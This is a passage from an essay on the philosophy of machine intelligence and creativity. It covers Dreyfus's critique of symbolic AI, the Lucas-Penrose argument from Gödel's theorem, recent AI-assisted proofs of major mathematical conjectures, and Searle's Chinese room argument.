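Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Creativity of Frontier LLMs in Automated Research*, assessed creativity without relying on opinion. They gave six models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro) 100 attempts each at improving a program that trains a small language model. The system ran every proposed change and kept only those that improved the result, which were between 22 and 28 per cent of the total. As one measure of novelty, the researchers counted how often a model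 altered a variable, or a combination of variables, that it had not touched before in that run. This is newness to the creator, in Boden's terms, counted directly rather than estimated from word probabilities.

There was a trade-off of a kind, because new directions failed more often than other changes. GPT-5.5 had the highest share of successful changes and the lowest share of new directions, often adjusting the same variables many times in a row, while Kimi K3 had the lowest share of successes and the highest share of new directions. But new directions made up 37 per cent of all attempts and produced 63 per cent of the total improvement. When one worked, the average gain was about three times that of a fresh adjustment to variables the model had already tried. These successes were both novel and effective, a combination that N = 1 − E excludes. The models were exploring only one small space,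 a training program and its settings. With only six models, the correlation between seeking new directions and final results (0.79) could be due to chance.

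## Skilled judgement: Dreyfus and machines that follow rules

Arguments about machine creativity depend mostly on what "creativity" means. The meaning of "machine" matters just as much in the work of Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who spent decades arguing that computers could not match human skill. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus accepted that somebody might one day build an intelligent agent with a body, out of parts sufficiently like a human being's. But he doubted that anyone could do it with a digital computer, especially with the kind of program researchers were then writing.

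Those programs belonged to what people now call symbolic AI, in which programmers represent facts as symbols and write explicit rules for manipulating them. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon led the field. Their Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous logic textbook. Their General Problem Solver compared its current state with its goal and looked for an operation that would reduce the difference. The three researchers compared this to taking a son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a battery, which a repair shop has. Such programs relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that often help but may fail. In 1957 Simon predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

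The RAND Corporation, where Newell and Simon worked on AI, hired Dreyfus to evaluate the research. According to Brey (2001), the contact came through Dreyfus's brother Stuart, a computer specialist there. The resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), compared the researchers to alchemists who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and assumed that gold would follow.

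### Zeroing in

Dreyfus's best example came from Newell and Simon's own evidence, in which a chess player thinks aloud. The player notices that an opposing rook is undefended, then works out what would happen if he pushed a pawn. Dreyfus called the second step "counting out" and agreed that computers could do it. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that people consider far fewer than 100 positions per move. Dreyfus thought this was too few for the player to have found the rook by checking every piece and its possible defenders. He concluded that the player had "zeroed in" on it through a vague awareness of the whole board, much as people are aware of a ticking clock that they notice only when it stops.

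Outside games, the difficulty is worse because nobody can list everything that might matter. Someone betting on a horse usually looks at its age, jockey and past results, but the race might depend on whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A program that checked every possibility would never finish, and one that ignored them would sometimes miss the decisive fact. Dreyfus argued that adding rules about relevance doesn't help. A knife means one thing at dinner and another in a fight, so the program needs a rule for recognising the situation. That rule needs another rule to pick out the situation's relevant features, and so on. People avoid this regress because they are already in a situation, with a body and needs that make some things stand out.

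Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that people also overlook allergies and quarrels. He accused Dreyfus of the "superhuman human fallacy", which was to show that machines could not be infallible and then write as though he had shown that they could not be as good as people. Papert was right about the racing example. Dreyfus's regress argument is better because it concerns how anyone could write the rules at all.

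Dreyfus attributed four assumptions to the researchers:

- **Biological:** the brain processes information in discrete steps, using something like on/off switches.
- **Psychological:** the mind works by applying formal rules to bits of information.
- **Epistemological:** people can express everything they know in formal rules, and a computer can use such rules to reproduce intelligent behaviour.
- **Ontological:** the world consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense independently of any situation.

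Riding a bicycle illustrates the difference between the psychological and epistemological assumptions. To stay upright, a cyclist winds along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. This rule describes what the cyclist does, but it does not explain how the cyclist's mind works, because no cyclist consults it. Dreyfus denied that such descriptions could, in general, produce skilled behaviour from moment to moment.

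Dreyfus's argument is about performance, and he thought Turing's imitation game was just the criterion that critics needed. He also gave an example of a failure to look for. In a conversation about promising authors, people understand "the idea is in the pen" at once, but Dreyfus expected a machine with rules about which objects fit into pens to reject the sentence or guess arbitrarily.

### Turing's answer

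Turing had considered a similar objection in 1950, which he called the argument from informality of behaviour. Critics argued that people cannot be machines because nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every circumstance. For example, a driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but those rules don't cover a fault that makes both lights appear together.

Turing accepted the point about the traffic lights but rejected the conclusion. He distinguished rules of conduct, which a person can know and act on, from laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature applied to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Someone who lived entirely by rules of conduct might be a kind of machine, but it doesn't follow that every machine lives by such rules. To show that people are not machines, a critic would have to show that no complete laws of behaviour exist, and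 failing to find such laws is weak evidence that there are none. Turing had written a small program that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anybody to work out from its replies how it would respond to an untried number.

Dreyfus replied that "laws of behaviour" is ambiguous. If it means laws of physics, human movements presumably obey them, but so do the movements of boats and aeroplanes. AI researchers were writing rules for handling information about the world, not trying to solve physical equations for every part of a body, and physics gives no reason to think that such rules exist for everything people do.

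This reply defends his case against symbolic AI well, but it gives up the broader claim about digital computers. Dreyfus granted that, with enough memory and time, a digital computer could simulate any physical device that processed information as the brain does. He suggested that such a simulation might be physically impossible, citing a calculation that no system can process more than about 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits per second per gram. That limit is too high to support his suggestion. If a brain has about 10¹⁵ connections between neurons and a computer updates each one a thousand times a second, the computer makes 10¹⁸ updates a second. A simulation might need far more detail than that, but the limit allows for enormously more processing.

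### The chess games

In October 1960 a ten-year-old beginner beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 35 moves. Dreyfus retold the story in 1965 and added, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". He was describing existing programs, and was perhaps too harsh even then. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, a program that MIT students had begun in 1959 could beat amateurs by 1962.

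One of its successors was Mac Hack VI, by the MIT programmer Richard Greenblatt, who added about fifty heuristics drawn from his own knowledge of chess. In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play it, and Dreyfus lost. *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017) gives the moves. A computing newsletter printed the game with Dreyfus's sentence about amateur chess as its only comment, and he protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not making a prediction. He was right about the sentence. But according to a later account on the blog of CASTAC, a group of anthropologists of technology, he believed that a computer could not beat even a child, a claim that does not appear in the 1965 report.

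But Papert reasonably asked what would count against Dreyfus if each failure was evidence of a limit and each success only showed that an earlier statement was out of date. The 1965 report had also said there would always be games that people could win and machines could not. On the next page, Dreyfus called this "only a practical objection" in the case of chess, since a computer could in principle calculate every possible game. By 1972 he was more definite, writing that Greenblatt's program seemed to have stopped improving and that this was to be expected given the limitations of digital computers.

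When annual computer chess championships began in the United States in 1970, some grandmasters, like Dreyfus, held that good players relied on intuition and that nobody could program it, according to Communications of the ACM. Newborn (2020), in *The Laughing is Over*, gives those tournaments much of the credit for the 1997 victory of IBM's computer Deep Blue over the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

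Deep Blue won mainly by counting out. It examined roughly 200 million positions a second and judged them by criteria that its designers had largely written by hand. Papert had suggested 30 as a plausible number of legal moves in a chess position. That makes 30⁶, or 729 million, sequences of six moves (three by each player), which Deep Blue could examine in less than four seconds. But each extra move multiplies the work by 30, so a computer a million times faster can look only about four moves further ahead unless it skips some branches. Exponential growth was a serious obstacle, as Dreyfus said, but speed and selective search were enough to overcome it. Papert had correctly objected that Dreyfus never asked what a much larger computer could do.

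The result also supported part of Dreyfus's case, his argument that intelligence is not a single scale and that success at chess would not bring a program closer to every other ability. In 1989 Kasparov had said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also read the best books and write the best plays, which he thought impossible. Deep Blue beat him without being able to do either.

### Programs, rules and computers

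Much of the quarrel comes from running together three claims: that the programs of the day were poor, that hand-written rules could never capture skilled judgement, and that no digital computer could do so. The evidence for the first was good. The regress of rules is an argument for the second. The third was the boldest, and the 1965 report makes it openly, saying that machines able to handle everyday, informal tasks "could not be digital computers". The report sorts intelligent activities into four kinds:

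| Activity | Examples | Dreyfus's verdict in 1965 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Word-by-word translation | Programmable | Programs already did it |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, draughts, reading typed pages | Programmable | Programs did it |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go | Programmable only to a small extent | Programs beat top players at chess in 1997 and at Go in 2016 |
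| Informal | Riddles, translation in context, recognising distorted patterns | Impossible for digital computers | Digital computers do it using learned networks |

Dreyfus also wrote in 1965 that the boundary of what computers could do was "near". Papert pointed out that this claim was hard to defend once Mac Hack was playing creditable tournament chess. Either that level of play was within the boundary, in which case the boundary was not near, or it was beyond the boundary, in which case Dreyfus's way of locating it did not work.

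### Networks that learn

A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers to improve the outputs, so nobody has to write rules about chess or grammar. Dreyfus knew of early networks in 1972 and thought the excitement about them premature, but he allowed in an endnote that a sufficiently complex network might learn. He also left open whether a "child computer" could gradually become intelligent, though he suspected that learning required the same human abilities as adult thought.

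Neural networks returned to favour in the 1980s. In a joint essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother described AI as two rival schools, one built on logic and problem solving, the other on statistics and learning. In the 1992 edition of his book, retitled *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus treated symbolic AI as a failed programme and took networks more seriously, because they could learn from examples without explicit rules. His main doubt was now about generalisation. Many patterns fit any set of examples, and he thought a network might need something like a human body and human needs to pick the ones that people would pick.

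Dreyfus was largely right that writing rules by hand was the wrong method for language and perception. Decades of it did not produce good general translation, and training networks did. In 1972 he said that chess programs needed something corresponding to the way a master sees promising and threatening areas of the board. AlphaZero, the chess program Google DeepMind announced in 2017, does something like this zeroing in. Its network learned from games against itself which moves look promising, so it could examine tens of thousands of positions a second and still beat a conventional program that examined tens of millions.

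But AlphaZero runs on digital hardware, and so do language models, which routinely make sense of odd sentences like the one about the pen. Dreyfus went wrong here because he used "rule" in two senses. Programmed behaviour, he wrote, is either arbitrary or strictly rulelike, so a machine faced with a new usage must apply a rule or guess. The premise is true if "rules" means the instructions a computer carries out, but the conclusion requires rules about *words*, and a network's instructions are only for multiplying and adding numbers. Turing had made a similar distinction in 1950, between the fixed rules by which a learning machine operates and the temporary ones that it changes as it learns.

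Dreyfus's claims about the body have fared worse than those about rules. In 1972 he wrote that a machine able to use a natural language would need a body to be at home in the world. Language models learnt to use language without one. Someone defending Dreyfus could answer that the models learnt from text written by people with bodies. That may help to explain the models' success, but the prediction was still wrong. According to Papert, Dreyfus also argued in 1967 that nobody could reasonably expect a computer-controlled arm to move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 matches against people, although it lost every match against the most advanced players.

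### Was he a good forecaster?

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judged Dreyfus's work "very prescient", although he was an outsider. They compared it with the optimistic proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which helped to found the field. They thought the Dartmouth experts should have been the more reliable forecasters by every reasonable measure, but Dreyfus proved more reliable. They also thought the field had missed some useful advice because of his hostile tone, and they criticised him for taking his predictions to extremes, since digital computers went on to do much of what he had ruled out.

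One objection is that a critic can often be right just by rejecting every forecast. If three-quarters of confident forecasts about AI miss their deadlines, someone who rejects them all will be right three-quarters of the time without knowing anything about computers. On this view, Dreyfus deserves little credit for doubting that a computer would be chess champion by 1967, and his claim that machines could never do something has to be judged separately, because a single success refutes it.

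Dreyfus did expect progress on simple formal problems, and he suggested that a chess player who could have a machine count out the possible moves would be a formidable opponent. He also ranked tasks by difficulty and gave reasons for the ranking. Part of it only recorded what programs could already do in 1965, but part was a forecast. He expected translation and the recognition of varied patterns to be harder for machines than chess, although children recognise faces easily and few of them play chess well. That forecast was correct, as computers mastered chess first.

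## Mathematical insight: the argument from Gödel's theorem

Dreyfus thought computers would be weakest at informal, everyday tasks. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued that they had a limit even in formal proof, where they seem strongest. In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), he used Gödel's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, to argue that minds cannot be machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

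### The theorem

A formal system has a precise language, a list of axioms and a set of rules for deriving theorems, all explicit enough for a computer to check any proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and the negation of that statement. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system with enough arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement undecided, meaning that it proves neither the statement nor its negation. (For part of this Gödel needed an assumption slightly stronger than consistency, which J. Barkley Rosser removed in 1936.)

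Gödel assigned a number to every formula and proof in the system, F, so that "this is a proof of that formula" became a relation between numbers that anyone could check by calculation. Claims about what F can prove therefore became claims in arithmetic, which F can express. Gödel then constructed a sentence, G, that is true exactly when F contains no proof of G.

Suppose F proved G. The proof would be a finite object, so F could also prove by calculation that it exists. But "a proof of G exists" is the negation of G, so F would prove both G and its negation. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true.

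### From the theorem to the mind

Lucas and Penrose used this result to argue roughly as follows.

1. Suppose that some machine can prove exactly the arithmetical statements that a certain person can prove.
2. The machine follows fixed rules, so the statements it can prove are the theorems of some formal system F.
3. F is consistent and contains basic arithmetic.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its sentence G.
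5. The person can see that G is true.
6. So the person can do something the machine cannot, which contradicts the supposition.
7. The same reasoning works for every machine, so no machine is equivalent to the person.

Lucas concluded that no machine can be a complete or adequate model of the mind. If he is right, nobody could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as a human being, even in principle (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*).

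The main problem is in step 5. The person sees that G is true by following the proof above, which shows that *if F is consistent*, G is true. F can prove this conditional too, because the reasoning is ordinary arithmetic once Gödel's numbering is in place. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, F cannot prove that it is consistent. If it could, it could also prove G. To establish G, which F cannot prove, the person must therefore know that F is consistent.

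People do know that some systems are consistent, or are as sure of it as they are of anything in mathematics. Nearly all mathematicians accept that Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, is consistent, and so they accept its Gödel sentence. But the usual axioms of set theory also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so a computer program that lists the consequences of those axioms will eventually print the same Gödel sentence.

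Step 5 requires much more, because the person must know that the particular system matching everything they could ever prove is consistent, and nobody has written that system down. People can be wrong about whether a system is consistent even when it is on paper and its axioms look obvious. The German logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that these laws led to a contradiction.

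### Turing's reply, and some later ones

Turing answered a version of the argument eleven years before Lucas published his. He used his own theorem about machines, which concerns questions such as "Will the machine specified as follows ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" For any machine that answers yes-or-no questions, a logician can fill in the specification so that the machine either answers wrongly or never answers. Turing briefly replied that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits.

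Turing didn't think this reply was quite enough, because catching a machine in an error does give people a feeling of superiority. But he pointed out that people often answer questions wrongly themselves, and that they outdo only one machine at a time, while another machine might answer the same question correctly. Even if every machine has a question that it cannot answer and somebody can, it does not follow that any one person can outdo every machine.

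Lucas knew Turing's theorem, and Lucas (2003), looking back in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, conceded that it was easier to prove and applied more directly to machines. He had preferred Gödel's theorem because it "gave me something more". It brought in truth, since people can recognise that the sentence the system cannot prove is true.

The philosopher C. H. Whiteley's *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962) compared the argument to a "logical conjuring-trick" and applied it to its inventor, Lucas, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Lucas would contradict himself by asserting it, while everyone else can see that it is true and say so, but nobody would infer from this that everyone else has a kind of mind that Lucas lacks.

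The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made the objection about consistency in *Minds and Machines* (1960), before Lucas's paper appeared. He pointed out that a person can prove only that *if* a machine is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove that as well. Reviewing *Shadows of the Mind* more than thirty years later, Putnam added that a program matching human mathematical ability might be too long and complicated for anyone to understand, in which case nobody could tell whether it was consistent.

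Lucas answered by putting the burden on his opponents. He argued that anyone who claims that a machine models a mind must say whether the machine is consistent. In standard logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine would prove that 2 + 2 = 5, which no sane person believes. If the opponent says that the machine is consistent, Lucas can take that as given and conclude that G is true. This doesn't work, because an opponent's assurance is not knowledge, and the machine could accept the same assurance and draw the same conclusion. A third possibility is that the machine could sometimes contradict itself and correct the mistake when it is discovered, as Lucas thought people do. Turing had said in a 1947 lecture that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent.

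In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (1995), the Stanford logician Solomon Feferman found a number of technical errors in Penrose's logic, most of which he thought Penrose could repair. His deeper complaint was about step 2, arguing that mathematicians find proofs through trial and error, analogy and guesswork, not by working through the consequences of a fixed list of axioms. Feferman agreed with Penrose that understanding matters to this work, but he didn't think Gödel's theorem could show it, because the theorem limits which statements a system can prove and has no bearing on how anybody finds the proofs.

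### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel was sympathetic to the idea that the mind surpasses every machine, but in a 1951 lecture he claimed to have established only that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or there are problems about whole-number equations that no human could ever solve by any proof.

If the mind is equivalent to a consistent machine, then that machine's Gödel sentence is a statement of arithmetic that neither the machine nor the mind can decide. The only way to avoid unsolvable problems of this kind is to deny that the mind is equivalent to a machine. Gödel hoped there were no such problems, but he had no proof. According to the logician Hao Wang's *From Mathematics to Philosophy* (1974), which records Gödel's views, Gödel also accepted that a machine equal to human mathematical intuition might exist. He thought people might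 even discover it by experience, but that they could not prove it was equal to their intuition or that it produced only correct theorems.

### Penrose's second version

In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose tried to avoid relying on independent knowledge that F is consistent. He argued as follows. Suppose I am F. I trust my mathematical reasoning to be sound, so F must be sound. A system is sound if it proves only true statements, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. Let F′ be F with "I am F" added as an axiom. Given the supposition, that axiom is true, so F′ is also sound, and its Gödel sentence G′ is therefore true. But I have just worked out that G′ is true by reasoning from "I am F", and whatever I can derive in that way is a theorem of F′. So F′ proves G′, which is impossible for a sound system by Gödel's theorem. The supposition is therefore false, and I am not F.

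This argument is cleverer, and it doesn't require inspecting F. Chalmers replied in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995) that the contradiction comes from a different assumption, that one can be certain of one's own soundness. Suppose Anna is certain that she proves only truths, and consider the sentence "Anna will never prove this sentence." If she proved it, it would be true, so she would not have proved it. She concludes that she will never prove it. But that is what the sentence states, so she has now proved it, and this contradiction arises without assuming that she is a machine.

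Penrose replied that he needed certainty only about a narrow class of statements, those of the form "this calculation never ends". This restriction blocks the simplest paradoxes, but a defender of machines still has an easy reply. If Anna is F and F is consistent, she cannot prove her own soundness even for those statements, so she was wrong to be certain of it. Most mathematicians would claim only to be usually right, and the argument doesn't apply to them.

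### What should a machine fail to do?

Taken literally, the argument from Gödel's theorem predicts that a consistent machine restricted to a system F will never prove the Gödel sentence of F. This is correct, but mathematicians usually work on problems about primes, equations and shapes rather than the Gödel sentences of machines. The argument would apply to those problems only if solving them required axioms or methods that no machine could have, and neither Lucas nor Penrose showed that it did.

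The meaning of "machine" also shifts. Lucas allowed in 1961 that people might one day build something with a mind of its own, but held that it would no longer be a machine in the relevant sense. By that definition, nothing engineers build could be a counterexample, so his argument can be refuted only by finding a fault in its logic.

Penrose went further. He held that the brain's physical activity gives rise to understanding and that no computation can properly simulate even that activity's outward effects, so a long enough interrogation would expose the computer. He differed from John Searle, whose Chinese room argument (the subject of the next section) allows perfect behaviour without understanding. Penrose's claim is about performance, but he did not specify how long the interrogation would have to be, so anyone defending the claim can always reply that a computer that has done well so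 far will fail later.

The claim that no machine can prove what mathematicians prove is easy to confuse with the claim that no machine has mathematical insight. The first uses a performance definition, so a machine's proof would refute it. The second could use a process definition, meaning that a machine does not find proofs by grasping the ideas that make them work, or an inner-state definition, meaning that it does not experience the moment when an idea becomes clear.

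### What AI had proved by December 2026

The claim about proof is now false. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous problem in mathematics, that he had found with the company's language model Claude. The German mathematician Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It states a precise condition on the zeros of a function connected with the prime numbers, and this condition tightly limits how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a standard estimate. That August, Anthropic had reported that Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but raised the proportion of the function's relevant zeros known to satisfy the condition from at least 41.6 per cent to at least 67.2 per cent.

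Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. The day after its release, the communities around Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Several checkers, written independently in different programming languages, accepted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

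Gödel's theorem is relevant to this work, but not as an obstacle to the machine. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, but that guarantee assumes set theory is consistent. If set theory is consistent, its own axioms cannot prove that it is, so people who trust the checkers have to assume it, as they would if a person had written every line.

An OpenAI model settled another major question in six papers dated 4 December 2026. The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any space matching the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, without creases or corners. The model disproved this by constructing an "exotic" sphere, which matches the ordinary one continuously but not smoothly. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted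 the theorem establishing one such sphere, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The papers give infinitely many.

There are two routes to the exotic spheres. One uses monopoles, which are objects from geometry, and has been checked in Lean. The other builds on "lasagna modules", which the mathematician Kim Morrison defined with Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was delighted, noted that the second route had no Lean proof yet, and invited readers to have their AIs work on one.

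Earlier in November, a research system built by the start-up Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture on the third day of a run. The theorem implies that a quantum computer answering yes-or-no questions on most random inputs cannot manage with exponentially fewer readings of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Lean has checked this proof too, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two computer scientists the conjecture is named after, reported that human experts had gone through and understood it. In September, OpenAI had solved the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for moving fluids. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* noted that it was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, and Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes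 and Lean* (2026) adds that OpenAI formulated its results fully in Lean.

Until the Riemann hypothesis was proved, a sceptic could reasonably suspect AI companies of choosing problems their systems happened to be good at. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, pointing out that people had named this problem in advance, more often than any other, as the sign of very advanced AI. A week before the proof, forecasters still expected it to take until 2035.

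Another objection is that people helped with the proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. So this proof is weak evidence about what Claude could do alone. But it would be odd to defend the impossibility argument on those grounds, because a human colleague who made a suggestion like that would get a share of the credit.

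### Proof and understanding

It is harder to say whether the machine had insight. Eight days after the release, Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was still no readable account of the argument. Alpöge said that a paper would be about 60,000 pages long, and he suspected that most of it was unnecessary. A proof that long gives little sign of the economy people associate with insight, although it can still contain a good idea.

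In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, published in September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, said that AI companies were harming the subject by treating famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

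For 2027, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every submitted paper to have a video in which one of its authors explains the work. The organisers said that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Authors may still use AI. The rule resembles Turing's oral examination, except that it tests the understanding of human authors.

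The view that proofs are not the point of mathematics predates machines that are good at them, so it can't be dismissed as the AI effect. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. The Fields medallist William Thurston discussed the resulting controversy in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), decades before any language model proved anything. He thought people wanted to understand *why* the theorem was true, and that the controversy had little to do with doubts about whether it was. Thurston held that mathematicians succeed when they help other people to think more clearly about mathematics.

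The Fields medallists can therefore fairly claim to be stating an old aim, and they do not redefine "solve". The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that proofs have historically been arguments that mathematicians can grasp and share, and that give each reader a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it. The outlet that published the essay calls this a "radical new definition" of proof, and the essay's title puts "proof" in quotation marks.

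A proof nobody can follow does lack something valuable, but mathematicians did not previously refuse to call a correct argument a proof because it was unilluminating. They count the four-colour theorem as proved, along with the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof filled thousands of pages across hundreds of articles. If "proof" now requires human understanding, then "AI has not proved the Riemann hypothesis" can be true without changing anything about what Claude and Alpöge did. The statement would also stop being true as soon as somebody wrote a good explanation.

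That could happen fairly soon, since an AI proof does not have to stay unreadable. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an October proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis that human experts managed to unpack. One mathematician called its implications "staggering". There is also no obvious reason why people must do all the unpacking. Gödel's theorem gives no reason to think that a language model can't write an account of the November proof from which mathematicians learn the main idea and use it on other problems. If it did, it would have met the medallists' aim as well as solving the problem.

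## Understanding: Searle's Chinese room

If a language model did write an account that taught mathematicians the idea behind a proof, the American philosopher John Searle would still have denied that it understood a word of it. He gave his reasons in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle had no quarrel with what he called weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. His target was strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things, and that its program explains how people understand them. (Some people now use "strong AI" to mean any very capable machine, which is a different idea.)

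### The story program and the room

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. If someone asks whether the man ate the hamburger, a reader will say no, although the story never mentions eating. Schank's program could give the same answer because it had a "script", a stored outline of what normally happens in restaurants.

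Searle then imagined carrying out the program's instructions himself. He knew no Chinese and doubted he could tell Chinese writing from Japanese or from meaningless squiggles.

1. Some people lock him in a room with a batch of Chinese writing.
2. They give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes alone.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules that tell him which symbols to hand back.
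4. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the rules the program.
5. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

The same people also give him stories in English and questions about them, which he answers as any English speaker would. To an outsider, his answers in both languages are equally good, but he understands the English stories and not the Chinese ones. Since he does everything the computer does, Searle concluded that the computer doesn't understand its stories either.

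The idea of a person acting as a computer predates Searle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* traces it to Turing, who in 1948 described a chess program written in English that a person could carry out on paper without knowing how to play chess. In a 1961 short story by Anatoly Mickevich, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

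The rules in Searle's room must include a method for doing arithmetic. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) points out that a Chinese speaker could ask for the sum of any two numbers, and no finite list of replies covers them all. This is consistent with Searle's argument, because he allowed the room any program, which would include a language model. A person could do a model's multiplications and additions by hand, though a model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce one token, which would take more than 6,000 years at one operation a second. Unlike Dreyfus's case against hand-written rules, Searle's argument applies to learned networks just as it did to Schank's program.

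### Syntax and semantics

Searle restated the argument in 1984 with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Programs are purely formal, or syntactic, meaning that they handle symbols by their form and not by what they mean.
2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor is enough to produce it.
4. So programs by themselves neither amount to minds nor are enough to produce them.

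The room is meant to support the third premise. The contents in the second premise involve what philosophers call intentionality, the feature of a mental state that makes it *about* something, as the belief that it is raining is about the weather. Searle held that thoughts have intrinsic intentionality, while words on paper have only derived intentionality, because they mean something only to the people who write and read them. In his view, when a computer prints "4" in reply to "2 plus 2", the 4 means something only to the user. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected this distinction. He thought all intentionality was derived, because saying that a person, an animal or a machine believes something is a way of predicting what it will do. The distinction also comes up in arguments about whether a machine could be responsible for its actions.

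Chalmers answered Searle's three premises with a parody: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The parody wrongly applies what is true of a text to the physical process of carrying it out. Searle's argument makes the same mistake, because strong AI is a claim about running programs.

Searle already had an answer to the recipe parody in 1980. The same program could run on a computer, on water pipes, or on stones and a roll of toilet paper, so if any of these fails to understand, the program isn't what produces understanding. A recipe, unlike a program, specifies its materials, such as flour and butter. The parody therefore doesn't refute Searle's conclusion, but it does show that his premises need support from an example of something that runs the right program and clearly understands nothing.

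### "Fancy footwork"

Searle expected critics to argue about the word "understanding". They told him that it comes in degrees and kinds, and that whether somebody understands something is often a matter for decision rather than a simple fact. He agreed with this but dismissed it as "fancy footwork", because he needed only clear cases. He understood stories in English, French ones less well, German ones less well still and Chinese ones not at all. His car and his adding machine understood nothing, and he wrote that a computer's understanding was also "zero", rather than partial like his understanding of German.

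The difficulty is that his clear cases are clear on every definition, and the room is not.

| Case | Answers questions about the story | Works out the answers as a reader would | Knows what the words are about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle with the English stories | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searle's car | No | No | No |
| The Chinese room | Yes | Depends on the program | Searle does not, and critics dispute whether anything else does |

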